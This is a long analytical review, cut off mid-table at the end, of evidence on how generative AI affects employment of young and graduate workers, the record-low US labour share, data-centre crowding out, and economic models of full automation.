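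Large job losses among young workers can be hard to see in these totals. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022. If they worked in the same mix of occupations as everyone else, about two thirds of them were in the two most exposed fifths, and an 11 percent fall in their employment there would remove only about half a percent of all jobs in the sample. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central bank, reached a similar conclusion from the government's household survey. The most exposed occupations' share of young workers' employment fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Since people aged 20 to 24 are only about 9 percent of the labour force, this can explain little of the rise in national unemployment.

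Comparisons that include every age group show even less of an effect. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. It also cites an October 2025 Yale Budget Lab study by Martha Gimbel and colleagues as evidence that employment in highly exposed occupations has been fairly stable.

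### Fewer new hires

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had mostly reduced their hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, as AT&T had. The rate at which these workers are dismissed has not risen much. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis for the Cleveland Fed published in November, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people who lose such jobs take longer to find new ones.

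Earlier, using data to September 2025, the Dallas Fed found that neither layoffs nor slower job finding among the unemployed explained the fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs. The two results may describe different people. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation and does not count as exposed. If firms stopped recruiting programmers from universities, there would be fewer young programmers, but the number of unemployed programmers in the survey would not rise.

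Finding a job has become harder for many other people too. *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), a study for the Richmond Fed, divides workers by how firmly they are attached to the labour market. The most attached group, about 55 percent of the population, is almost always in work, and a second group of about 14 percent is unemployed more often. In past recessions, leaving unemployment became harder for both groups at the same time. But according to an earlier article in the same Richmond Fed series, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for the most attached workers between November 2022 and September 2025, and by only 2 points for the second group. The fall was steepest among attached workers in AI-exposed occupations. A smaller gap between the two groups opened in the early 2000s, as personal computers spread.

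Borovičková and Macaluso then calculated how much each group contributed to the national fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment. They found that workers in exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the fall and less exposed workers for about half, and concluded that AI is important but that general economic conditions matter more. Their calculation assumes that AI affects only workers in exposed occupations. If programmers who cannot find programming jobs apply for other work, the people already seeking that work take longer to find it, as happens when displaced machine operators apply for warehouse jobs. The calculation attributes that delay to general conditions.

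Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, add that workers in exposed occupations have also become less likely to switch jobs, while their work activities have changed more than other people's. Among all unemployed Americans, 27.6 percent had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks in October 2026. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking* (2026) found that the share of long-term unemployed was above its pre-pandemic level in most age and education groups. Graduates are still less likely than others to be long-term unemployed, but the gap is narrowing.

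In Sweden, the losses are not confined to the young. The Swedish Trade Union Confederation compared registered unemployment across 369 occupations between November 2022 and July 2026. Social Europe's *Sweden’s White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* reports that the number of unemployed people rose by 45 percent in white-collar occupations and fell by 6 percent in blue-collar ones, the opposite of the pattern in earlier downturns. New vacancies fell by about 49 percent for white-collar work and 28 percent for blue-collar work.

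| Exposure of white-collar occupation | Rise in registered unemployment |
|---|---|
| Second quarter | 10% |
| Third quarter | 41% |
| Most exposed quarter | 47% |

Unemployment rose with exposure to AI, but most of the increase was between the second and third exposure quartiles, and the most exposed occupations did only slightly worse than the third quartile. This is not quite what one would expect if AI were the main cause. The union's researchers warn against treating the figures as proof, because Sweden went into recession and interest rates rose at about the same time as generative AI arrived.

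### New graduates

Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to New York Fed figures cited by SIEPR. It is now higher than unemployment among all workers, Gaines (2026) reported for NPR in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*. Some of this change began long before generative AI. According to Kaymak in Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says*, graduates' advantage in finding jobs began to decline after 2000.

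If AI had recently become good enough to replace beginners, the graduates of 2026 should have had unusually high unemployment that summer. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the government's household survey. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Each year this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in other months, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

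Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking. This rate was almost two percentage points higher but also showed no significant increase in 2026.

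Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market but weaker evidence against a slow decline, because the summers used for comparison include 2024 and 2025, when the payroll study already shows a gap. The household survey could also miss a modest rise in unemployment, since few of its roughly 60,000 households include a recent graduate. It also counts a graduate who hoped to write software but now serves coffee as employed. Fairlie and Wu's finding and the payroll study's can both be true if young people shut out of exposed jobs are taking other ones, as young women did after the switchboards closed.

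The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* reports that the share of new graduates in work has fallen by 3.2 percentage points since April 2023. It attributes this to a slack economy in which firms neither hire nor fire many people. A companion article, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, also finds a smaller role for AI. It finds that growing demand for AI skills, which the bank measured from job advertisements, explains a meaningful part of young people's recent difficulties because it raises the requirements for a first job, even where AI does none of the work.

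### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, and firms that stop expanding hire fewer beginners. In *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) object that AI cannot have had an effect so quickly. In software development and customer service, the two occupations that the payroll study presents as typical, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023. For AI to be the cause, firms would have had to decide within about six months of ChatGPT's release that it could replace their junior staff.

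The Stanford economists largely accept the point about timing. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that with firm controls the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later date makes an effect of AI more plausible, because by 2024 AI systems were better and more firms used them. But it also reduces how much of the 19 percent shortfall AI can explain, because that figure is measured from November 2022 and includes the earlier fall.

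They are less willing to accept interest rates as the explanation. Using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates, they found that the most sensitive occupations, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by more than average, whether or not the occupation was sensitive to rates. The estimates cover broad occupational groups and workers of all ages, so they might miss it if young workers are especially sensitive to rates. Still, the gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after rates had peaked, which is hard to explain by rates alone.

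A related explanation is that many firms, especially in technology, over-hired in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back. If this were the only cause, the decline should have stopped once exposed young workers had returned to their pre-pandemic position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that these workers had done so by November 2022, so the later decline took them below it. The gap also remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

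The effect of remote work is harder to separate from that of AI, because jobs done entirely on a computer are usually both easy to do from home and exposed to AI. Beginners learn by watching and asking colleagues, so employers with many staff at home may prefer to hire experienced workers. SIEPR cites new evidence that employers in remote-friendly occupations have shifted towards experienced workers since the pandemic. In 2026, Fairlie and Wu compared occupations and found some relationship between graduate unemployment and the availability of remote work. The payroll gap remains after controlling for remote work, but because remote work and AI exposure are so closely related, a small error in measuring either could cause the effect of one to be attributed to the other.

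The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers shrinks when the Stanford economists account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. Both findings suggest that the payroll study is partly measuring the older decline in graduates' prospects. But the 2025 version found the gap both in occupations that employ many graduates and in those that employ few, where it extended to workers as old as 40.

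Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom probably explain much of the fall up to 2023. They don't explain well why the gap kept growing for another two and a half years, or why it is largest where people hand whole tasks to AI. AI therefore probably caused some of the later shortfall, but existing studies don't show whether it caused most of it or a small part.

### What an exposure score leaves out

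Almost all of this research relies on exposure scores, which researchers build in different ways. The score behind the main payroll results comes from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks by whether a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time they take. The Swedish researchers used an index of how much AI's capabilities overlap with those an occupation requires. SIEPR's comparison of unemployment uses a score published in 2021, and the Richmond Fed's economists used one from 2020. Both scores are older than ChatGPT, which may be one reason studies of the same labour market reach different conclusions.

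These scores don't measure whether a firm uses AI. An insurance clerk gets the same score whether the company has automated its claims or still uses paper forms. The scores also don't show whether AI replaces workers or makes them more valuable. SIEPR describes a call-centre study in which an AI assistant helped novices and less skilled staff resolve 30 percent more problems per hour but did little for the most skilled. This could lead a firm to hire more beginners, since they become productive sooner. But if the number of calls stays the same, the firm needs only about 77 beginners to do what 100 did before.

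Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that whether productivity raises or lowers employment depends partly on how much more customers buy when a service becomes cheaper. If 100 programmers write 100 programs a year and AI halves the time each program takes, all 100 programmers will still be needed only if customers buy at least 200 programs a year.

| Programs that customers now want | Programmers needed |
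|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 150 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 |
| 250 | 125 |

The exposure score is identical in all four rows, so economists may measure exposure correctly and still disagree about whether exposed occupations are growing or shrinking. In software, for example, employment has fallen steeply among young developers but risen among experienced ones. SIEPR cites research showing that total employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly, and that advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other jobs in the year to mid-2026.

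### Firms that use AI

AI use is hard to measure directly, and estimates of adoption vary widely. The Census Bureau's business survey finds that about 20 percent of firms use AI. Ramp, an expense-management company, finds that more than half of its clients pay for AI, but technology firms are over-represented among them. In a nationally representative household survey, over 40 percent of employed people say they use AI at work, while a survey of executives puts the figure at over 80 percent of employees. The figures differ partly because large firms adopt AI more often, so the share of workers whose employer uses it is much higher than the share of firms that do. The Census Bureau also widened its question in November 2025 from AI used to produce goods and services to any use, so its figures before and after that date are not comparable.

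Most firms that use AI still use it in only one or two departments, or only occasionally. Only 5 percent of firms in the Census data report any effect on their employment, and as many report gains as losses. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed, 80 percent of executives said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or their productivity. These figures make a large national effect unlikely so far, but they do not rule out an effect on beginners, because an executive who leaves junior posts unfilled may not think of this as a change in headcount.

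Ramp's economists reported in June 2026 that firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years, and that the growth came from the firms that spent the most on AI per employee. This growth may have come partly at the expense of their rivals, as with firms that bought robots.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study of Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which linked workers' use of AI to records of their employers. According to SIEPR's summary of the Danish research, AI changed what people did and how they spent their time at work but had not affected their employment, hours or earnings. The study avoids the main fault of exposure scores because it measures actual use, but it covers only one small country and the early years of a technology that has since improved a great deal.

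### Announced AI layoffs

Companies increasingly give AI as a reason for dismissing staff, and by June 2026 it was the most cited reason in one tally of announced American job cuts. These announcements are poor evidence of what AI can do. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 would rather tell investors it is becoming more efficient than admit a mistake. Others cut staff to pay for chips and data centres, even if no AI system takes over the work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. The investor Marc Andreessen says companies are heavily overstaffed and use AI as an excuse. Both have a commercial interest in people not blaming AI for unemployment, but independent labour economists are also sceptical.

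Counting layoffs that companies attribute to AI would mislead even if every announcement were honest, because the measurable effect so far is on hiring. In a survey, personnel managers said AI shows up more in merged roles and in posts they decide not to fill than in layoffs. Companies do not announce that they recruited fewer graduates. Layoff counts could therefore exaggerate AI's effect on existing staff and miss its effect on beginners.

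### Whether people are investing less in skills

Kulveit and colleagues predict that investment in human skills will fall in anticipation of better AI, so the fall should begin before AI is good enough to justify it. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider the early decline in the payroll study too fast for AI to have caused, but it could have happened if some firms stopped hiring beginners because they expected better systems. Interest rates could also explain the decline, and no study has yet separated the two explanations.

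Fewer junior jobs mean less training, whatever the employer's motive. Experienced workers have done well because they know things that people learn on the job, from colleagues and practice. Young people who are not hired do not start learning these things. Each firm saves money by recruiting experienced people and leaving the training to others, so in ten years the industry could be short of the workers who now seem safest from AI. Firms may be counting on AI to do those workers' jobs by then.

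There is much less evidence on what students are doing. Gaines reports that many recent graduates believe AI has made it harder to find work, and that belief could affect younger students' choices whether or not it is right. *The young worker problem*, by the blogger readysaltedcode, describes a study that found a barely statistically significant 14 percent fall in the rate at which young people entered highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. According to the study, some of those who did not enter these occupations may have chosen less exposed fields or gone back to education. A student who trains as a nurse instead of a programmer has not invested less in skills, so a fall in entry to exposed occupations would not by itself confirm the prediction.

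Babina, He and Jiang (2026), however, find in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* that investment in AI raises firms' productivity by building up organisation capital, the lasting knowledge about how to produce efficiently that a particular firm gains by doing its work. They infer this from employees' descriptions of their jobs and trace the gains to jobs that require AI skills. Firms that adopt AI are therefore still investing in knowledge, but that knowledge is useful mainly inside the firm, and the people who build it already have skills that most beginners lack.

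### The records that would separate the explanations

A new AI model reaches every city on the same day, so researchers cannot compare cities as Feigenbaum and Gross did and have to compare firms instead. The most useful data would link monthly payroll records, including each worker's age and occupation, to records of when each firm began to use AI, for which tasks and how intensively.

Such records would help researchers distinguish between the rival explanations. If AI replaces beginners, a firm should hire fewer of them after it starts using AI for their tasks, while similar firms that have not started should hire as before. If interest rates or earlier over-hiring are to blame, hiring should fall at both kinds of firm. If remote work is responsible, the fall should track firms' policies on working from home. Anticipation of AI is the hardest to detect, because hiring would fall before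 a firm adopts it, and economists would ordinarily take that as a sign that something else was responsible. Researchers would therefore need data on managers' expectations as well as their AI purchases.

Each existing source has only part of the data needed. ADP has ages, occupations and monthly employment for millions of workers but no record of AI use. Ramp has data on what its clients spend on AI, but its clients are not typical firms. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms but relies on their own judgement of how AI has affected their employment. Denmark comes closest because researchers there can link workers' AI use to their employers' records. Repeating that work with 2026 AI systems would be especially valuable.

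The records would also have to cover whole industries, so that jobs lost at a firm's rivals count against the jobs it adds. And they would have to follow people who were not hired, for example by linking university records to tax records. Autor and colleagues had nearly two decades of linked data on the towns hit by Chinese imports, while researchers have barely three years of data on the graduates who began looking for work in 2023.

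## The record low in the American labour share

If AI is moving income from workers to owners, the labour share should eventually fall. The American labour share is now at its lowest since the official series began in 1947, but most of the fall came before generative AI, and economists dispute how far the share has really fallen and why.

### The official series

The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that American workers received between 60 and 65 percent of income from the end of the Second World War until 2001, when their share began to fall (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 61.7 percent in the 1990s, and has averaged 55.5 percent since the start of 2020 (Scheid, *Labor share of economic growth hits new low*, 2026). It was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (Rogelberg,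 *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*, 2026).

The latest labour share is 53.0 percent, a preliminary figure for the third quarter of 2026 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau calls this a record low. It had first put the second quarter lower, at 52.8 percent, but has since revised its figures from 2021 onward and raised that estimate. A difference of a few tenths of a point between releases therefore means little.

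A simple identity shows where the latest fall came from:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.5 percent, output per hour by 2.1 percent and the price of output by 4.1 percent. Pay needed to rise by about 6.3 percent to keep the labour share steady, so the share fell by 1.7 percent, or nearly one percentage point. Rising prices contributed more to the fall than rising productivity. Prices rose at an annual rate of 7 percent in the second quarter, during inflation that Roytburg (2026) describes as oil-driven in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*. Labour could regain some of that loss if pay catches up.

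The long decline is harder to dismiss. Since the end of 2000, output per hour has risen by 66 percent and inflation-adjusted hourly pay by 25 percent, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times. Pay would be a third higher if it had kept pace with output per hour. The fall in the labour share from its 1990s average accounts for only about half the gap. The other half arises because consumer prices have risen faster than the prices of what businesses sell, the same distinction Crafts drew for industrial Britain.

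### Five ways to count

Kulveit and colleagues treat the labour share as having stayed near 60 percent. Whether that is right depends on the measure.

| Measure | Period | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: businesses outside farming, including the self-employed | Q3 2026 | 53.0% |
| The same sector, leaving out taxes on production and imports | 2022 | 61% |
| Employees' pay and benefits, whole economy | Q3 2026 | 49.6% |
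| Wages and salaries alone, whole economy | 2026 | 41.2% |
| International Labour Organization | latest | 55.8% |

The last figure comes from Kıvanç (2026), *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53*, a Turkish press report that puts the world average at 53 percent and Germany at 62.9 percent. On the second measure, American workers still receive about 60 percent. But that measure also fell by eight points between 2000 and 2022, so it supports the level that Kulveit and colleagues give but contradicts their claim that the share has been stable.

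Self-employment accounts for part of the difference between the measures. Suppose a plumber with her own business earns $100,000 for 2,000 hours of work, and employees in her sector cost $40 an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes her labour is worth the same hourly rate, so it counts $80,000 as labour income and the other $20,000 as a return on her van and tools. The employee-pay measure excludes all $100,000. Tax law also encourages owners of small firms, and partners in law firms and hedge funds, to take their pay as profit. If more of them do so each year, the labour share falls even though nobody's work or income has changed.

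Depreciation affects all five measures because they are gross, meaning that output includes what firms spend on replacing worn-out equipment. If output is 100, workers receive 53 and replacement takes 17, then workers get 64 percent of the remaining 83, which is the income people can spend or save. If firms switch to chips that wear out sooner, and output and replacement both rise by 6, the gross labour share drops from 53 to 50 percent while workers still get 64 percent of net income. AI spending goes largely to chips and software, so the gap between the gross and net labour shares will probably widen.

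Housing affects only the measures that cover the whole economy. National accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would pay as tenants and count it as capital income. When houses become more expensive, the economy-wide labour share falls, though much of the gain goes to people who also work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out owner-occupied housing, government and non-profit bodies, so its series covers only about three quarters of the economy.

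### Customs duties and retained profits

Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that tariffs caused the recent fall. The official series divides workers' pay by the market value of output, which includes taxes, such as customs duties, that go to neither workers nor owners. For example, if a business produces 100 and pays its workers 55, a new duty that raises the market value to 102 lowers the measured share from 55 to 53.9 percent, although workers and owners still split 100 as before. Prakken removed these taxes from the calculation and found no fall between ChatGPT's release and the first quarter of 2026.

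A rough check using the bureau's revised index numbers puts the labour share at about 54.7 percent in the first quarters of both 2024 and 2025, 54.0 percent a year later and 53.0 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Almost all of the fall since early 2024 came after early 2025, which fits the timing of the tariff increases. Taxes could plausibly have risen by the little over 1 percent of output needed to explain the first 0.7 points, but not by the nearly 2 percent more needed within six months to explain the next point. Prakken's objection therefore holds for the period he examined but probably not for the two quarters after it.

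*The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026), published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes the broader objection that income that does not go to wages does not necessarily go to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 percent, rental income by 92 percent, and taxes on production and imports by 87 percent. Companies' after-tax profits grew by 113 percent, but dividends and interest together grew by only 52 percent, because firms kept most of the additional profit to reinvest.

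Long is right that the government and homeowners received part of what wages lost. The argument about reinvested profits is much weaker, because those profits still belong to the shareholders, who own a more valuable company as a result. Companies have also gained. Domestic corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 percent of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, up from 9 percent in the year before the pandemic.

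### Machines, dominant firms and bargaining power

One explanation economists give for the long decline is that capital goods became cheaper. The economist Brent Neiman and a colleague found that labour shares had fallen in most of the countries they examined, and generally fell most where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest. This explanation depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is also central to Allen's account of British industrialisation. If machines become 10 percent cheaper and firms use 20 percent more of them, firms spend more on machines in total and the labour share falls. If firms use only 5 percent more, they spend less and the labour share rises. Cheaper machines can lower the labour share in this way only if the elasticity is above one, and published estimates range from about 0.5 to 1.5.

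Automation, as Acemoglu and Restrepo define it, avoids this difficulty because it lowers an industry's labour share whatever the elasticity. But they inferred automation largely from falling labour shares, so their measure cannot also show what made those shares fall.

A third explanation is that a few very productive firms have taken a larger share of sales. If two firms have equal sales, and one pays 70 percent of its income to workers while the other pays 30 percent, the average is 50 percent. If customers move until the second firm has three quarters of the market, the average drops to 40 percent, though neither firm has changed the share it pays to workers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart in 2025 with fewer than a tenth as many employees. Scheid reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the decline since the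 pandemic happened within industries and resembled the declines around earlier recessions. Their finding suggests that the economy has not simply shifted towards industries that employ few people, but customers could still have moved between firms within each industry.

Workers' bargaining power may also have declined. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages. Neiman doubts that either this or market power is the main cause, because the labour share also fell in countries with strong unions and labour laws, such as Germany and Japan. Newer data weaken his point, because the average labour share in eleven other rich countries, including those two, rose slightly between 1995 and 2021. This suggests that something specific to the United States has lowered its labour share in recent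 decades. American unions, tax rules and large technology firms are all still possible causes.

### Looking for AI in the figures

Neiman thinks AI is a leading possible explanation for the rapid decline of the past five quarters, but his evidence is mostly that anyone who uses ChatGPT can see how much work it could do. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the decline largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to older automation, cost-cutting and investment.

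AI could lower the labour share without replacing any workers, by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. Information-technology firms now account for about 30 percent of the earnings of S&P 500 companies, up from less than 20 percent before the pandemic, and they employ relatively few people. Competition might later reduce these profits, as it often has in the past, but the loss of workers' tasks would be harder to reverse.

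Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis provide the most direct estimate in an April 2026 study, which the investment writer Larry Swedroe summarises in *AI Is Growing the Pie — But Not Sharing It Equally*. They measured how exposed each industry in each American state was to AI, using the occupations it employed before 2020, and compared output, jobs and pay between 2017 and 2024. By 2024, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than another had 7 to 10 percent more output, about 4 percent more employment and a wage bill about 5 percent higher. Labour received only about 29 percent of the additional output.

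An industry with an output of 100 and wages of 60 has a labour share of 60 percent. If output rises by 10 percent and wages by 5 percent, workers receive 3 of the additional 10, and their share falls to 57.3 percent. Swedroe puts the fall at about five percentage points, but these figures imply a fall of less than three points, which is roughly 5 percent of the original share.

Employment and pay rose where AI worked alongside people, but where it could do tasks by itself, the wage bill fell and employment did not change significantly. This resembles the payroll evidence that young workers' losses are greatest where users hand whole tasks to AI.

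Some of the output gains that the study attributes to AI may be the pandemic's effect on computer-based work. The gains appear abruptly in 2021, when very few firms used generative AI. Swedroe credits early tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. But industries full of office workers had other reasons to do well that year, since their staff could work from home and demand for digital services was high.

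### Data centres and the investment they displace

In *AI Versus Everything Else*, published on 6 October 2026, the economist Paul Krugman argued that AI could also harm workers regardless of what AI systems can do. When an economy is close to full employment, borrowers compete for a limited amount of credit, so a surge of spending by one group raises interest rates for everybody. Economists call this crowding out and usually attribute it to government deficits. Krugman thinks spending on AI is now having the same effect.

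Higher interest rates deter investment in long-lived assets much more than in short-lived ones. A chip that lasts five years costs a fifth of its price each year, plus interest. If the interest rate rises from 5 to 7 percent, that yearly cost rises from 25 to 27 percent of the chip's price, an increase of 8 percent. For a building that lasts fifty years, the yearly cost rises from 7 to 9 percent of its price, an increase of 29 percent. AI companies therefore keep buying chips while builders postpone houses and factories.

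*Krugman* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, recalculated the evidence from official data. Between December 2023 and July 2026, annual spending on building data centres rose by about $55 billion, while other private construction fell by about $100 billion. Since the second quarter of 2023, investment in information technology has risen by about one percentage point of GDP, and other private investment has fallen by about 0.85 points. Both rose during the technology boom of the late 1990s. Krugman attributes that joint rise largely to money from abroad that is not arriving this time.

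A few days later, Krugman estimated in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* what this means for labour. A large data centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running. The American economy has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. If the largest data-centre companies spend more than $10 trillion by 2032, as one forecast predicts, their capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it otherwise would have. Krugman expects this to hold down wages rather than cause mass unemployment. He traces the argument back to Ricardo's on machinery.

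The calculation may overstate lasting job losses because its $700,000 average probably includes houses, which American statistics count as fixed assets. Houses employ almost nobody once built, and Krugman names housing among the sectors that have lost the most investment. If data centres mostly displace homes, the lasting loss of jobs is much smaller than ten million, and the harm is more expensive housing. The construction figures also do not establish that the AI boom caused the decline, since the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to fight inflation before the boom began.

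Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, had already objected to an earlier version of Krugman's case. Smith thinks Krugman understates the construction jobs that data centres create, because Krugman looked at construction spending instead of employment, and ignores the benefits to public finances and consumers. However, construction jobs end when the building work does, and Krugman's later argument concerns the decades afterwards. Krugman's case for some crowding out is plausible, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

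### Higher wages from a lower share

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share has raised American wages and that a further fall would probably raise them again. David Autor is the economist who led the research on Chinese imports. The starting point is the same identity as for the wage bill:

wage = labour share × output per hour

Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling both labour and capital doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above that level, automation raises wages while reducing workers' share of output.

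They then estimated that the labour share was above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve rich countries they examined, using data for 1954 to 2019 for the United States and from 1995 for the others. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent, would raise wages by 2.4 percent. On this estimate, the falling share contributed about 16 percent of the growth in American real wages over the period.

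For wages to rise by that much, output per hour would have to grow by about 3.4 percent each time the labour share shrank by 1 percent. That is a very large gain, and it depends on a questionable step. In the simplest version of their model, with an elasticity of one (they estimate 0.92 for the United States), the best labour share for wages is

1 ÷ natural logarithm of capital per hour worked

With $200 of capital per hour, wages peak at a labour share of 19 percent, far below the actual share. If the same capital is written as 0.2 thousand dollars, its logarithm is negative and wages always rise with the labour share, though only the unit has changed. A sound estimate requires evidence on how much work a dollar of machinery does in a newly automated task, which the cost saving in Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study measures. Here the choice of units sets that quantity without any evidence.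 The theorem stands, and wages can rise while the labour share falls, but the estimates are not strong evidence that they would.

Autor and Kausik also acknowledge that their result assumes innovation or additional capital lowered the labour share. If dominant firms lowered it by charging more, or by paying workers less than their output is worth, wages would fall. Record profit margins make that assumption hard to take for granted in the 2020s.

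### Who receives the income from capital

A lower labour share makes households less equal only because people own capital much more unevenly than they earn wages. By the Federal Reserve's estimates, the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine tenths of all the shares that households own, and the poorer half hold about 1 percent. Houses and pensions are more widely spread. For any group, such as the richest tenth,

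group's share of income = labour share × group's share of wages + capital share × group's share of capital income

Suppose the richest tenth receive 30 percent of all wages and 75 percent of all capital income. When the labour share is 60 percent, they get 48 percent of total income. If it falls to 50 percent, they get 52.5 percent. The increase of 4.5 points is the ten-point fall multiplied by the difference between 75 and 30 percent. If the group's shares of wages and capital income were equal, the fall would not change its share of total income. These figures leave out any change in inequality among wage earners, which automation can also increase.

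Suppose now that output also grows from 100 to 120, so that total wages stay at 60. The income of the other nine tenths rises from 52 to 57, because they own some capital too, and that of the richest tenth rises from 48 to 63. Both groups are better off on average, but the richest tenth now has most of the spending power.

Krugman (2026) points out in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that the division between workers and owners is not clear-cut, because neither group is uniform. A nurse with a retirement account gains a little when profits rise. A hedge-fund partner whose pay counts as profit appears in the statistics as an owner, though much of that income comes from work that AI might one day do.

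## Economic models in which machines can do every job

Ricardo thought that people would have no work to sell if machines could do everything that people do. Economists have since modelled this case, and most find that people could still have jobs, but they disagree about what those jobs would pay. Nobody can measure the answer, because looms, switchboards and industrial robots all left most work to people. The models' results therefore depend on assumptions, above all about whether some work will always need a person.

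Most of these models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do every task that people can.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. This ranking has little to do with how hard people find the tasks. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computing, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal.

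In Korinek and Suh's model, jobs are made up of very small tasks. Teaching an economics class, for example, includes recalling theories, forming sentences and reading students' expressions. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine such tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, reads, judges and rewrites text, all of which people did long before AI. If machines can do every small task, they can also do any new job made up of them, so the reinstatement effect no longer helps workers.

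People can do every task, and machines can do those up to a limit that rises as computing improves. Production needs every task, and more work on one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to an economy with ten units of capital for each unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
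|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise at first because machines supply more and more of what people's remaining tasks depend on. When machines can do 70 percent of tasks, each automated task has about 14 units of capital and each remaining task only about 3 units of labour, so people are scarce and well paid. As machines take over more tasks, the same number of people are spread over fewer of them. When machines can do 91 percent, each task has 11 units of either labour or capital, and employers no longer have a reason to pay a person more than a machine. By then, wages have fallen by almost four fifths from their peak, even though machines still cannot do 9 percent of the tasks.

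The table holds capital fixed. In practice people save and build more machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and saving. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, as they would if the brain's computing power sets a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. If there is no maximum, the outcome depends on how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With their parameter values, wages rise indefinitely if that share shrinks by less than 18 percent a year, and they rise fastest when it shrinks by 9 percent. Above 18 percent, wages collapse even though machines never become able to do every task.

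They simulated four scenarios. The dates come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
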